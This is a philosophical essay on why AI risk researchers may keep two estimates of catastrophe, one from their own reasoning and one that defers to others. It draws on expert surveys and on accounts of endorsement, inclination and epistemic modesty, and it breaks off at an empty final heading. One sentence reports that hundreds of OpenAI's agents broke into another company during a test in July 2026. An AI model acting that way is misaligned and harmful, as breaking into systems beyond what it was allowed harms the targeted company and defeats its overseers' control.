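# Holding one view of AI catastrophe for research and another for decisions

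## Why one researcher may hold two estimates of AI risk

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often estimate the chance that it will cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss of human control. Their estimates range from well under 1% to over 90%, and years of argument have done little to narrow the gap. Some researchers respond by keeping two estimates. They base the first on their own reasoning and use it to decide what to work on. They adjust the second toward other people's views and use it when giving advice or making choices in their own lives.

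Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on AI, once gave two estimates of AI risk in a single answer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, posted a recording of the question-and-answer session on 27 June 2024. About 38 minutes in, Hinton says he actually thinks the existential threat from AI is above 50%, but he doesn't say so because other people think it is lower. He adds that a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" is something like 10 to 20%.

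People have since quoted Hinton's two figures separately, so a reader who sees only one of the following statements would not know that he had a second number. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations that accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives only the figure above 50%. Six months after the METR session, The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) gave only the 10 to 20%, this time for extinction within three decades. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everybody within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, though nobody knows how to estimate it.

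A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hinton's figure above 50% is his independent impression, the credence he reaches by assessing the arguments himself and setting aside the bare fact that others disagree. A colleague could change it by showing him a new argument, but not merely by reporting a lower number. The 10 to 20% is his all-things-considered credence, which also counts other people's opinions, and their reliability, as evidence. The difference is so large that, in a weighted average, his own figure would carry less than two-fifths of the weight even if everybody he knows put the risk at zero.

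A researcher works from a conviction that isn't quite the same as either of her credences. Someone who spends three years building tests for AI systems that hide their aims will usually assume, while at work, that such systems are coming and would be dangerous. This working conviction guides which questions she picks and which results she defends, and it can be much starker than either credence. Philosophers have argued that a person can commit to a claim in this way without fully believing it, and they call such commitments "acceptance" or "endorsement".

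### How far apart the estimates are

Hinton shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for the same line of work. Bengio said in 2023 that he put the chance of catastrophe at around 20%. LeCun, while chief AI scientist at Meta, put it below 0.01%. Hinton's independent impression is more than five thousand times LeCun's figure.

Some of the spread comes from wording. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), gave two estimates for the ten years after people build powerful AI: a 20% chance that most humans die, and a 46% chance that humanity has somehow irreversibly messed up its future. Recent estimates from current and former AI company employees are also hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several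 in a note. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives more than 10% for extinction within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% but names no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The compilers at If Anyone Builds It also object to single figures, because a high number may come from someone who thinks the world can't prevent the catastrophe or from someone who thinks it can but won't.

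So it matters how much of the split remains when everyone answers the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) describes the 22 participants. Eleven were "skeptics" who had earlier put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine of those were superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

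The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse in which world output stays under $1 trillion a year, or the population under one million, for at least a million years. The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants read, made forecasts and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each had a call with someone from the other side and had to summarize that person's view.

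The median skeptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything a skeptic had told them. A fourth had moved some probability from catastrophe, as the study defined it, to an AI "takeover" that people might survive. Misunderstanding explains little of the gap between the camps, since Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of it either. Participants also forecast events due by 2030, and learning the outcome of the event most likely to narrow the gap would have reduced it only from 22.7 percentage points to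 about 21.5.

The organizers picked these 22 people because they disagreed, so the figures can't show how the wider field divides. The figures are also three years old, from a time when GPT-4 was new. But the result is good evidence that able people can understand each other, spend weeks on the question and still end up with estimates more than a hundredfold apart. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published an account of the project as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

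The newest large survey of the wider field is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts, a research group that has run such surveys since 2016, collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The survey's definition of catastrophe is broader than FRI's because it includes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and doesn't require a collapse in population. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across three phrasings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

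The median doubled in a year, from 5% in the 2023 round, but this overstates how much respondents' estimates changed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 mean as 16.2%, so the mean rose by only about two points. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents, depending on the phrasing, had already given at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Once that share passes one half, the median must be at least 10%, so a small shift in answers can double it.

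AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and about a tenth replied. Researchers at the companies that build the most advanced systems are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. Everyone answered before the events of 2026, including the July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test.

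Other recent surveys define catastrophe differently. In late spring 2026, FRI asked its panel about a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Across all the questions FRI has put to this panel, on AI progress in general, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses a much lower threshold of more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. The experts gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe within five years if development continues as usual. That 10% is not directly comparable with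 the AI Impacts median, which refers to a far more severe outcome, the end of human control.

### How the camps form

Estimates of AI risk differ partly because people start from different assumptions. The skeptics in FRI's project relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned started from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals of most continents, once a more intelligent one arrived. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the skeptics distrusted as a guide to the future. This difference in weight can make estimates diverge even when people start with the same one. Suppose two researchers both begin at 10%, and both read a careful argument that advanced AI will seek power. The first thinks such an argument is four times as likely to turn up if the danger is real as if it isn't. The second thinks clever people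 could write one either way, and puts the ratio at 1.1. Using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising credences, each multiplies the odds of 1 to 9 by their ratio, which takes the first to 31% and the second to 11%. After three such arguments, if each counts as fresh evidence, they are at 88% and 13%. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, and philosophers call this kind of divergence rational polarization.

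The camps also look for different evidence. The events that would most have changed the minds of the concerned related to alignment research, while the skeptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and about AI systems seen to seek power in harmful ways, so a year spent on one camp's doubts may not persuade the other. People also trust different informants, and for both groups one of the most telling signs would have been a change of mind among their own peers. Trust in the companies' staff is also contested, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind herself invites suspicion because a lab pays her. A researcher who learns all this may reason that with other teachers she would have joined the other camp, and lower her confidence. Or she may reply that every belief has a history, and that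 learning the history of hers makes her arguments no weaker. Both camps can be reasonable while one of them is badly wrong about the risk, and knowing why they disagree doesn't help her tell which.

### Meeting halfway or holding fast

The two replies match positions that philosophers have worked out on much smaller matters. Ana and Ben are splitting a restaurant bill, and each works out one share in their head. They have done this dozens of times and have been right equally often. Ana gets 43 euros and is 95% sure of it before Ben says he got 45.

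Conciliation is the view that Ana should move her credence toward that of an equally competent person who disagrees. Here her credence in 43 should fall to a little under one half, since either of them may have made a mistake and both might have. Steadfastness is the view that she may keep her credence the same, or nearly so. If she added correctly, the items on the bill support 43 as well as they did before Ben spoke, and his mistake is no reason to doubt a correct sum. Conciliation seems sensible for a restaurant bill, partly because a phone can settle the matter in seconds. But if the friends agree on "about 44", they have settled on a figure neither of them got, and if they also forget their own sums, a third person can't check those sums for the mistake. So even someone who plans to act on the compromise has a reason to keep a record of their independent impression.

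Nobody can look up the right answer on AI catastrophe, and it isn't clear who counts as a researcher's peer. Superforecasters have the better forecasting record, but mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, as Rosenberg and colleagues point out. Safety researchers know the subject better but have no record on events of this kind. The people a researcher knows matter just as much. If she moves toward the view of "everybody I know", her estimate will depend heavily on whether those people are FRI skeptics (0.12%), typical respondents to AI Impacts (10%) or people who attended a Harvard event on AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer of about 50% among that audience. Neither the audience nor a researcher's circle is a random sample, since the audience chose to attend and a researcher has usually chosen her colleagues.

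Some decisions are the same whichever estimate a researcher uses. One of the skeptics in FRI's project held that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity calls for the same policy as a 25% chance. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers want to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems, and people can want that at quite different levels of alarm. Other decisions depend on the number, such as how much growth or medical progress a government should give up for safety, or whether to take a job at a company that builds the systems. A researcher with an independent impression of 50% and an all-things-considered credence of 15% has to know which of the two she is using for these decisions. She also has to know whether she may let her camp's picture of the risk guide her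 research questions and arguments, as a working conviction, while she uses a compromise estimate to decide what to advise and what to do.

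## Commitment to a theory without believing it

In some roles, people can acceptably commit to claims they don't believe. For example, a juror may feel sure that a defendant is guilty because she has seen a video that the police obtained without a warrant. If the judge tells her to disregard the video, she has to reach a verdict from the rest of the evidence. If that evidence is weak, she should vote to acquit, even though she still thinks he did it.

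Philosophers who defend this separation between research and belief use cases like hers to try to show that a researcher can spend years on a theory, argue for it and plan experiments around it while her credence in it stays too low for belief.

### Acceptance as a policy

L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), distinguishes believing a claim from accepting it. A person who believes a claim normally feels it to be true when she thinks about it, and she can't produce that feeling by deciding to. Acceptance is a policy of using a claim as a premise when working out what to do or think, and she can adopt or drop it whenever she has a reason to. Cohen asks whether a jury's verdict should report what the jurors believe or what they accept. A juror might believe that the defendant did it but accept, for the length of the trial, that he didn't.

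The philosopher Michael Bratman pointed out in 1992 that what people accept also varies with what they are doing. Someone planning a large building project might have a range of likely costs for each contractor. To decide whether she can afford to start, she assumes that every bill will be at the top of its range, because running out of money halfway would be far worse than waiting a year. If a friend then offers her a bet on the final cost, she names a lower figure, though her beliefs about the bills haven't changed. An engineer who designs a safety test on the assumption that the AI system is trying to deceive her may likewise accept that assumption only for the task, without believing it.

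Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that a scientist who accepts a theory needs to believe only that it gets everything observable right. She can stay undecided about whether the unobservable things it describes exist. But she also commits herself to a research programme, in which she tries to explain new phenomena in the theory's terms and uses it to decide which experiments to run. Robert Millikan, for example, measured the charge of the electron by watching oil drops move in an electric field. Atomic theory described this charge but left its value open, and his experiment supplied the value. If van Fraassen is right, Millikan could have done this without believing in electrons.

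None of these examples explains why anyone should choose a theory she thinks is probably wrong. The juror is following instructions, the builder is afraid of running out of money, and Millikan was working with a theory that most physicists already favoured.

### Endorsement

Will Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* (2018) starts with the example of Ellie, an entomologist who has made that choice. She studies the Madagascan sunset moth, which has brightly coloured wings. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic, and on balance Ellie thinks so too. But a newer idea is that the moths signal to one another with the colours and polarized light from their wings. Few people are working on this idea and nobody has done behavioural studies on it, so Ellie takes it up. She publishes in its favour, answers objections and sometimes states outright that it is true,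 though away from work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

Fleisher calls her attitude endorsement. He gives seven conditions for endorsing a theory within a field of research:

1. She is ready to assert the theory, or to express commitment to it in some other way.
2. She takes herself to have a duty to defend it.
3. She uses it as a premise in further reasoning.
4. She shapes her research programme partly around it.
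5. She sticks with it through serious objections and contrary evidence.
6. She regards it as a live option, so she doesn't know it to be false.
7. She aims, in endorsing it, to help the field's inquiry go well.

Endorsement differs from belief most clearly when the evidence is against a theory. It is irrational to believe something you think is more likely false than true, but Ellie can endorse the signalling theory at a credence of 20%. She couldn't endorse it if a decisive experiment had ruled it out. An engineer who designs a bridge with Newton's mechanics doesn't endorse Newton's theory in this sense, because she knows it is strictly false and has no wish to see it vindicated. In *A Defense of Endorsement*, a later reply to critics, Fleisher loosened the account in two ways. The seven conditions now describe typical endorsement, so someone can fail to meet one of them and still endorse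 a theory. He also allows that a person may both believe and endorse the same theory, since her commitment may be firmer than her belief alone would justify.

An endorsed theory should guide only research in its field. Ellie reasons from the signalling theory when she plans a study, but she shouldn't bet her savings on it. Fleisher treats engineering and advice on public policy the same way as betting, because beliefs and credences should depend only on evidence, while endorsement also depends on other considerations. A researcher in AI safety could therefore endorse the claim that advanced systems will seek power and build three years of experiments on it, but use her all-things-considered credence when she decides how much to put into her pension.

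### Reasons to work on a theory

Fleisher distinguishes two kinds of reasons that bear on whether to endorse a theory. Intrinsic reasons concern whether the theory is true, while extrinsic reasons, which he calls "inquisitive reasons" in his later papers, concern whether work on it will help the field learn more. His simplest example of an extrinsic reason is testability. It is a good reason to start work on a theory, but it barely supports the theory's truth, since plenty of testable claims are false. A useful analogy can be another extrinsic reason. Chemists who followed John Dalton could picture atoms as billiard balls, which suggested questions to ask.

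A researcher can have reason to take up a theory because few others are working on it, although that is, if anything, a reason to doubt it. Her temperament counts too, since she will probably defend a theory with more energy if she invented it or simply likes it. Letting that liking affect her credence would be motivated reasoning, but Fleisher thinks she may let it affect her endorsement, because a field benefits from keen advocates.

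Critics have asked which benefits to inquiry count as reasons to endorse a theory. Suppose hunger makes people think badly, and the lab working on theory A is next to a good sandwich shop. Endorsing A would then help inquiry a little, yet nobody thinks the shop is a scientific reason to endorse A. Fleisher answers that an extrinsic reason has to promote a field's aims in a way that the field's own standards allow. He compares this to a chess player who might win by moving his rook so that his opponent sees a frightening tattoo on his arm, but who has no chess reason for the move.

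Fleisher is less strict about another case, in which an atheist scientist can get a large grant only if he believes in God, and would use the money to discover a great many truths. Fleisher agrees with most philosophers that it would be irrational for the scientist to believe in God for that reason, but he suggests that the scientist might rationally endorse theism. This is hard to reconcile with his stricter verdict on the sandwich shop. A funder's preference looks no more like a scientific reason than a convenient lunch does, and the standard he states should exclude both. The stricter verdict seems right for AI risk, where a researcher's funder may belong to one of the camps.

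To weigh the two sorts of reason against each other, Fleisher uses decision theory. The options are acts of endorsing, one for each theory, and the researcher should choose the act with the highest expected value:

$$EV(A_a) = \sum_i P(S_i \mid A_a)\, u(A_a \,\&\, S_i)$$

Here $A_a$ is the act of endorsing theory $a$, each $S_i$ is a way the world might be, $P$ is her credence, and $u$ is the value she puts on having endorsed $a$ if the world is that way. Fleisher adds five constraints on $u$ to this standard formula, three of them from the philosopher Patrick Maher. Endorsing a theory must be worth at least as much if the theory is true as if it is false, endorsing a consistent theory must be worth at least as much as endorsing a less informative one, and endorsing a contradiction must never be worth more than the alternatives. Fleisher's fourth constraint is that the value rises with the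 difference her own work would make to a project's chance of success, which tends to spread researchers across theories. His fifth, Inertia, makes a theory much more valuable to her once she has endorsed it.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Ellie's credence is 70% in the warning theory and 20% in the signalling theory. Endorsing the warning theory is worth 10 to her if it is true and 1 if it is false. Few people work on signalling, so she would make four times the difference there, and endorsing it is worth 40 if true and 4 if false. The expected values are 7.3 for warning and 11.2 for signalling, so she endorses signalling. Then a bad result cuts her credence in signalling to 5% and raises her credence in warning to 85%. If the payoffs are unchanged, she should switch, because the expected values are now 5.8 for signalling and 8.65 for warning. But if endorsing signalling has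 doubled its payoffs for her, its expected value is 11.6, and she keeps endorsing it.

Fleisher doesn't expect scientists to do such sums, and offers the theory as a standard for judging their choices. He justifies Inertia on the grounds that contrary evidence is sometimes misleading and that a field loses a lot when people drop costly projects at the first bad result. That is a good argument for some inertia, but he sets no upper limit on it. If the increase is large enough, Ellie will keep going until somebody proves her wrong. That might happen in entomology, but a researcher who endorses a theory about AI systems that nobody has built yet could wait a long time for a refutation, so she would need a stopping rule from somewhere else.

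### Inclination

Ellie picked her theory partly because others had neglected it. Many researchers would instead say they hold a view because it seems right to them, and Zach Barnett tries to allow for this in *Philosophy Without Belief* (2019). He assumes that conciliation is correct and applies to most disputes in philosophy, which would mean that philosophers can't rationally believe their controversial views. They could still defend those views the way competitive debaters defend an assigned side. But debaters don't arrive at their side through their own thinking, and Barnett suspects that many philosophers do their best work on views they sincerely identify with.

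His example is Pat, who finds the arguments for physicalism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical, persuasive. Most of her profession agrees at first but later swings toward dualism, which treats the mind as something over and above the physical. Pat reads the new arguments and thinks they are weak. Since she respects her colleagues, her credence in physicalism may drop below one half, and if she had to bet, she should bet on dualism. Yet it would be strange if she had to call herself a dualist because dualism had become popular, when physicalism still seems more plausible to her each time she goes through the arguments. She is still inclined toward physicalism, in the sense that it seems right to her once she sets aside what other people think.

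It isn't obvious what kind of mental state this is. *Six Roles for Inclination*, also by Barnett, considers several answers using the example of Ash, who plays on a five-person logic team. The players each work alone on a problem with two possible answers. They then vote, and the majority answer becomes the team's answer. Ash arrives at p, but before voting she glimpses the answer sheet of Violet, the team's best player, and sees that Violet chose not-p.

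The evidence in a logic problem always supports the correct answer, and Ash thinks Violet is probably correct. So Ash believes that the problem probably supports not-p, even though she gets p whenever she tries to solve it. Her inclination toward p is therefore not a belief about what the problem itself supports.

Another suggestion is that Ash's inclination is whatever she would have believed without seeing Violet's answer. But suppose Ash always looks at other people's sheets unless she is alone in the room, and when she is alone she panics and comes up with nothing. Then she would have believed nothing without Violet's answer, yet she is plainly inclined toward p. It doesn't help to ask what she would have believed if she had reasoned perfectly from the problem alone, because that is just the correct answer, which she thinks is probably Violet's.

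*Six Roles for Inclination* settles on treating Ash's inclination as a judgement she makes now, on part of her evidence. She leaves out what her teammates think, much as the juror leaves out the video, along with anything that rests on it. Say the question is whether p is a tautology, and Ash, who remembers that a tautology is a logical truth, answers yes. Violet answers no, and Ash begins to suspect that "tautology" means a contradiction. Violet's answer is her only ground for this suspicion, so she sets both aside, and her inclination is still yes. If Violet's answer instead led Ash to check her work and find a slip, her inclination would change, because the slip is evidence that doesn't depend on what Violet thinks.

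An independent impression of AI risk works the same way, except that it is a number. If a researcher rechecks her argument because a colleague's estimate is much lower, and she finds a gap in it, her independent impression should change.

In practice it can be hard to tell opinion from evidence. *Six Roles for Inclination* ends with a historian who wants to know what a long-dead thinker believed. Some of the best evidence is the opinions of the thinker's contemporaries, who may have talked to him. AI researchers face a similar problem when an employee of an AI company says he is alarmed. He is giving an opinion, but he may have seen systems that outsiders haven't.

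### The logic team

Ash now thinks that p is probably wrong, but she may still help her team by voting for it. Suppose, using Barnett's figures, that Violet is right 90% of the time, that Ash and the other three players are each right 75% of the time, and that whether one player is right doesn't affect whether another is. The team is then right 92.8% of the time if everyone votes for their own answer, and 90% of the time if everyone copies Violet.

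The team's vote can be more accurate than its strongest player, Violet, because the four weaker players sometimes outvote her when she is wrong. When Violet is right, the team needs only two of the other four to agree with her, which happens 94.9% of the time. When she is wrong, at least three of the four have to be right, which happens 73.8% of the time. Weighting these figures by 0.9 and 0.1, the chances that Violet is right and wrong, gives the team a 92.8% chance of being right.

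Ash's own vote is a closer call. It matters only when the other four players split evenly, with two ordinary players for p and the third siding with Violet for not-p. Ash has also arrived at p. An ordinary player is right three times for every time she is wrong, and Violet nine times, so the odds on p are 3 × 3 × 3 to 9 × 3, or 27 to 27. The team does equally well whether Ash votes for her own answer or copies Violet's. *Six Roles for Inclination* is therefore not quite right to use these figures to illustrate a case in which she does best to vote for p.

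If Violet is slightly less reliable, at 85%, the example works as intended. Ash still thinks Violet is more likely to be right than herself, and her credence in p falls to about 35%. But if the other four votes are tied, the odds on p are 27 to 17, a probability of about 61%. Ash should vote for p even though she thinks it is probably false, because it is probably true in the only situation where her vote decides the outcome.

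| How the team votes | Violet right 90% of the time | Violet right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes for their own answer | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Only Ash copies Violet | 92.8% | 90.0% |
| Everyone copies Violet | 90.0% | 85.0% |

Even in the 90% case, the team has a reason to forbid copying. If one more player copies Violet, she controls three of the five votes, the others can no longer outvote her when she is wrong, and the result drops to 90%.

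All of this depends on the players making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that Violet fails only on problems too hard for anyone on the team, and that the others are still right 75% of the time overall. Then the others' votes can never correct her mistakes. Voting separately would make the team right about 88.5% of the time, which is worse than copying her. Ash could also work out that Violet must be right whenever the two of them disagree.

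AI risk researchers fall somewhere between these two extremes, but probably not close to independence, because they read the same papers, have often learned from the same people, and mostly choose colleagues who share their outlook. The logic team example gives them another reason to record their independent impressions, but if ten people in one office all say 50%, their answers don't amount to ten separate checks. The example also doesn't show that anyone should act alone on her inclination, since Ash can reasonably vote for an answer that is probably wrong because the team acts on the majority vote.

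### When to act on which

Barnett describes a doctor, Holly, who has to act both alone and as part of a group. She is one of fifty doctors who treat an illness and also do research on it. Two drugs, X and Y, are available, but nobody can safely take both. Forty-five doctors are inclined to think X works better, while Holly and four others are inclined toward Y. In past disputes of this kind, the larger group has been right nine times out of ten. Holly should give her patients X, since she has no reason to think she judges drugs better than her colleagues. But she may well do her research on Y. The doctors will learn more as a group if some of them study Y, and Holly will probably study it well because it seems better to her.

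Barnett doesn't think there is a general rule for such cases, and treating patients may be harder to separate from studying them in a real hospital. He does think that when a researcher forms her inclination, she should correct for her own biases, such as a weakness for elegant theories, but set aside the fact that others disagree with her. If everyone took disagreement into account, the whole field would end up undecided, with nobody left to press either side, whereas people who correct for their own biases can go on disagreeing. An AI researcher who discovers that dramatic stories sway her should therefore lower her independent impression of the risk. If she learns only that the superforecasters put the risk near 0.1%, she should leave that impression where it is and adjust her all-things-considered credence.

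Holly and Ellie both work on the less popular option, but only Holly thinks it is the better one. Ellie finds the warning theory more likely, and not just because her colleagues do. She can still decide to endorse signalling, but she can't decide to be inclined toward it, just as she can't decide what a sum comes to. Endorsement therefore covers more cases than inclination does, but Barnett would say it lacks the sincerity he was looking for.

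He has also raised the worry that combining researchers' endorsements will count some opinions twice, because an endorsement may already take account of what other people think. Fleisher replies that a researcher should weigh her inclination, among other things, when she chooses what to endorse, because she'll work harder on a theory that seems right to her and spot more objections to its rivals. She can report her inclination separately when somebody wants to combine judgements.

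This seems a fair settlement, and it suggests that an AI risk researcher needs both notions. Her independent impression is an inclination, which she should report to anyone collecting estimates, while her working conviction is an endorsement. If her own estimate of the risk of catastrophe is 5%, she isn't inclined to think that catastrophe is coming. She can still take the danger as given in her research, provided she thinks it is possible and that the field will learn something from the work.

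The philosopher Julia Staffel offers another way to describe an estimate that a person holds but doesn't fully stand behind. She distinguishes terminal attitudes, which conclude a piece of reasoning, from transitional attitudes, which people form along the way. A detective who has read half of the witness statements may lean strongly toward one suspect without being ready to arrest him. Staffel applies the distinction to people who learn that they may have made a mistake. When Ana, splitting the restaurant bill, hears that Ben got 45 euros, she can no longer justify 43 as her conclusion, but she can still justify it as a working answer while she checks the sum.

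That describes many independent impressions of AI risk well, since people revise them as they read and argue. It also explains why someone might be reluctant to act on her own impression. But Ana can finish checking in a minute, whereas nobody expects to finish checking an estimate of AI risk before deciding where to work or what to recommend. Researchers have to settle on some credence for those decisions while they are still reasoning.

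### Whether it is honest

When Ellie writes that the moths use their colours to signal, her readers may assume she believes it. Ordinarily, a person who asserts something she doesn't believe is lying or careless, and several philosophers have said that endorsement licenses insincere assertion.

Fleisher answers by distinguishing two kinds of assertion that researchers make. Sometimes they add to the shared evidence, for instance by reporting the result of an experiment. Readers will take their word for it, so they need to believe what they report and have good grounds for it. At other times they propose an answer to a question that the field is still debating. Nobody at a conference comes to believe a contested theory just because the speaker has asserted it. The audience expects to debate the theory and usually does. In that setting, he says, asserting a theory presents the speaker as endorsing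 it, so she misleads nobody if she does endorse it.

He adds that sincerity doesn't depend only on belief. Someone who says "Go home!" while secretly hoping the other person will stay is insincere, whatever she believes about what will happen next. On this view, a speaker is sincere if she cooperates with her listeners and doesn't mean to deceive them.

This would allow an AI safety researcher to argue in print that advanced systems will hide their aims, even if she thinks there is only a 20% chance that they will. She would still be wrong to describe her test results as more alarming than she thinks they are. This distinction is hard to maintain because researchers report results and defend theories in the same paper, often in the same paragraph.

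A related debate is about whether researchers must believe what they publish. Alexandra Plakias argued in 2019 that philosophers may publish claims they don't believe, and Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright argued in 2021 that scientists needn't believe the conclusions of their papers either. Wesley Buckwalter, Işık Sarıhan and Rima Basu have objected. One of their worries is that academics have strong career reasons to publish whatever will get attention, and a rule that they must believe what they publish might hold them back. Fleisher expects such a rule to make things worse, since people who need to believe a claim to publish it will find ways to talk themselves into it. How researchers would respond is an empirical question that philosophical argument alone won't settle.

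Sarıhan also worries that a writer may think all her readers understand that she is only advocating a theory, when some of them assume she believes it. Fleisher concedes that this will sometimes happen, but he thinks lively debate is worth the confusion, and that academics should do more to explain how their journals and conferences differ from places where they address the public. His defence is therefore weakest for a field whose papers outsiders read as warnings.

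### Whether it is spineless

Other critics complain that endorsement is too weak a commitment. Elizabeth Jackson, in *How Low Can You Go?*, objects that a person who only endorses her views will give them up as soon as she leaves the seminar room. Fleisher describes the sort of case she has in mind. A philosopher argues at a conference that a certain theory of knowledge is correct, but when someone asks him over drinks whether he believes it, he says no, he's only about 40% confident. Jackson wants to be able to stand up for her convictions in every setting, in both belief and action. It seems worse to her if the conviction is a serious one, such as that factory farming is wrong, and somebody tells her that she may act as if it were true but mustn't believe it.

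Fleisher replies that it is reasonable to believe some controversial claims. He thinks he knows that factory farming is wrong, because he can see that the animals suffer, and because habit and appetite explain why so many people disagree. But nobody can simply see that an abstract theory, such as a theory of knowledge, is true, and nothing comparable explains away the disagreement about it, so he thinks an honest person's credence in it should be low.

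He also argues that endorsement can explain a kind of intellectual courage that belief can't. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren risked their careers by pursuing the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, against the medical consensus. If researchers could commit themselves only to what they believed, they would have to drop such an idea when the evidence turned against it or else believe it irrationally. Someone who endorses it can admit that it is probably false and keep working on it. The example is more appealing because Marshall and Warren turned out to be right, but the argument doesn't require every such project to succeed, as long as enough of them do to make them worthwhile for the field.

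Jackson instead thinks that disagreement should lower a philosopher's credence in her theory but needn't destroy her belief in it. Her credence reflects how strong the evidence is, whereas in believing the theory she takes a stand on what the world is like. If one horse in a race has a 48% chance of winning and neither of its two rivals reaches 30%, it can seem reasonable to believe that the favourite will win, even though it is more likely to lose than win. Similarly, a philosopher might believe her theory because it is more likely than each of its rivals.

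Many philosophers will deny that this is belief, since it lets a person believe something she thinks is probably false. Whether she counts as believing it also depends on how she divides up the alternatives. The favourite is the most likely of the three horses to win, but if the question is only whether it will win, the answer is probably no. Jackson replies that people who inquire into something want to find the true theory, so they should compare their own with specific rivals rather than with its bare denial. That makes sense for theories of free will, but it is less convincing for AI catastrophe, where the bare denial, that no catastrophe happens, is one of the answers people most want to know about.

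Jackson's view leaves a person with a conflicting belief and credence, so she too has to say which should guide action. She admits that she isn't fully satisfied with her answer, which is mostly to let people act on their beliefs, partly because a field benefits when its members argue for what they think. But she makes an exception where acting on a false belief would carry a serious risk. Someone who believes that eating factory-farmed meat is permissible, but has a low credence that it is, should perhaps still avoid eating it.

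## How AI risk researchers keep two estimates

Some people who worry about AI were separating the two estimates before Fleisher and Barnett published their accounts. In a 2008 blog post, the cryptographer Hal Finney discussed what to call the opinion a person forms on her own and the one she holds after considering other people's opinions. His readers began to call them "impressions" and "beliefs". The habit of separating them spread mainly through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and the overlapping "rationalist" community, whose members try to reason better. Many AI safety researchers came to the field through one or the other.

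### The argument for deferring almost completely

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who works on biological risks, argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) for applying conciliation to nearly everything. Lewis thinks a person should give her own view no more weight than the view of any other equally competent person. If a hundred such people have considered the question, her own reasoning should hardly affect her all-things-considered credence.

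Lewis's main argument uses the example of two friends looking at a tree. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed about this one. Adam is still 80% sure that it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. Oliver hasn't seen the tree and has no reason to trust one of them more than the other, so he should say 60%. If he did the same for ten thousand trees, his errors would be smaller on average than if he favored either friend's estimate. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally reliable, so Lewis concludes that they should say 60% too.

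Adam should end up with the same answer as someone who hasn't looked at the leaves, odd as that may seem. His observations already went into his 80%, so if he adjusts the compromise because the leaves look convincing, he counts them twice. If other people know far more than he does, he should move most or all of the way to their view. Lewis compares this to someone who can read an atomic clock and so learns nothing more about the time by looking at a sundial.

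Lewis wants people to keep thinking for themselves, because if everyone deferred to the experts, nobody would discover the experts' mistakes. So he distinguishes a credence "by my lights", which is an independent impression, from a credence all things considered. A researcher can conclude that the experts are wrong and argue publicly for her own theory, while accepting that she is more likely to be mistaken than they are. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who compares himself to a worker ant. Sumner tries to reach his own conclusions about the economy so that his profession has something new to consider, but he says that if he were made dictator, he should carry out the policy most economists favour.

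One critic replied that if Sumner sees no reason to prefer his own view to Paul Krugman's, he shouldn't believe it. Lewis mostly agreed. He thought Sumner had an impression that his own theory was right, but would take a position between the two views if forced to bet.

### Which estimate should steer research

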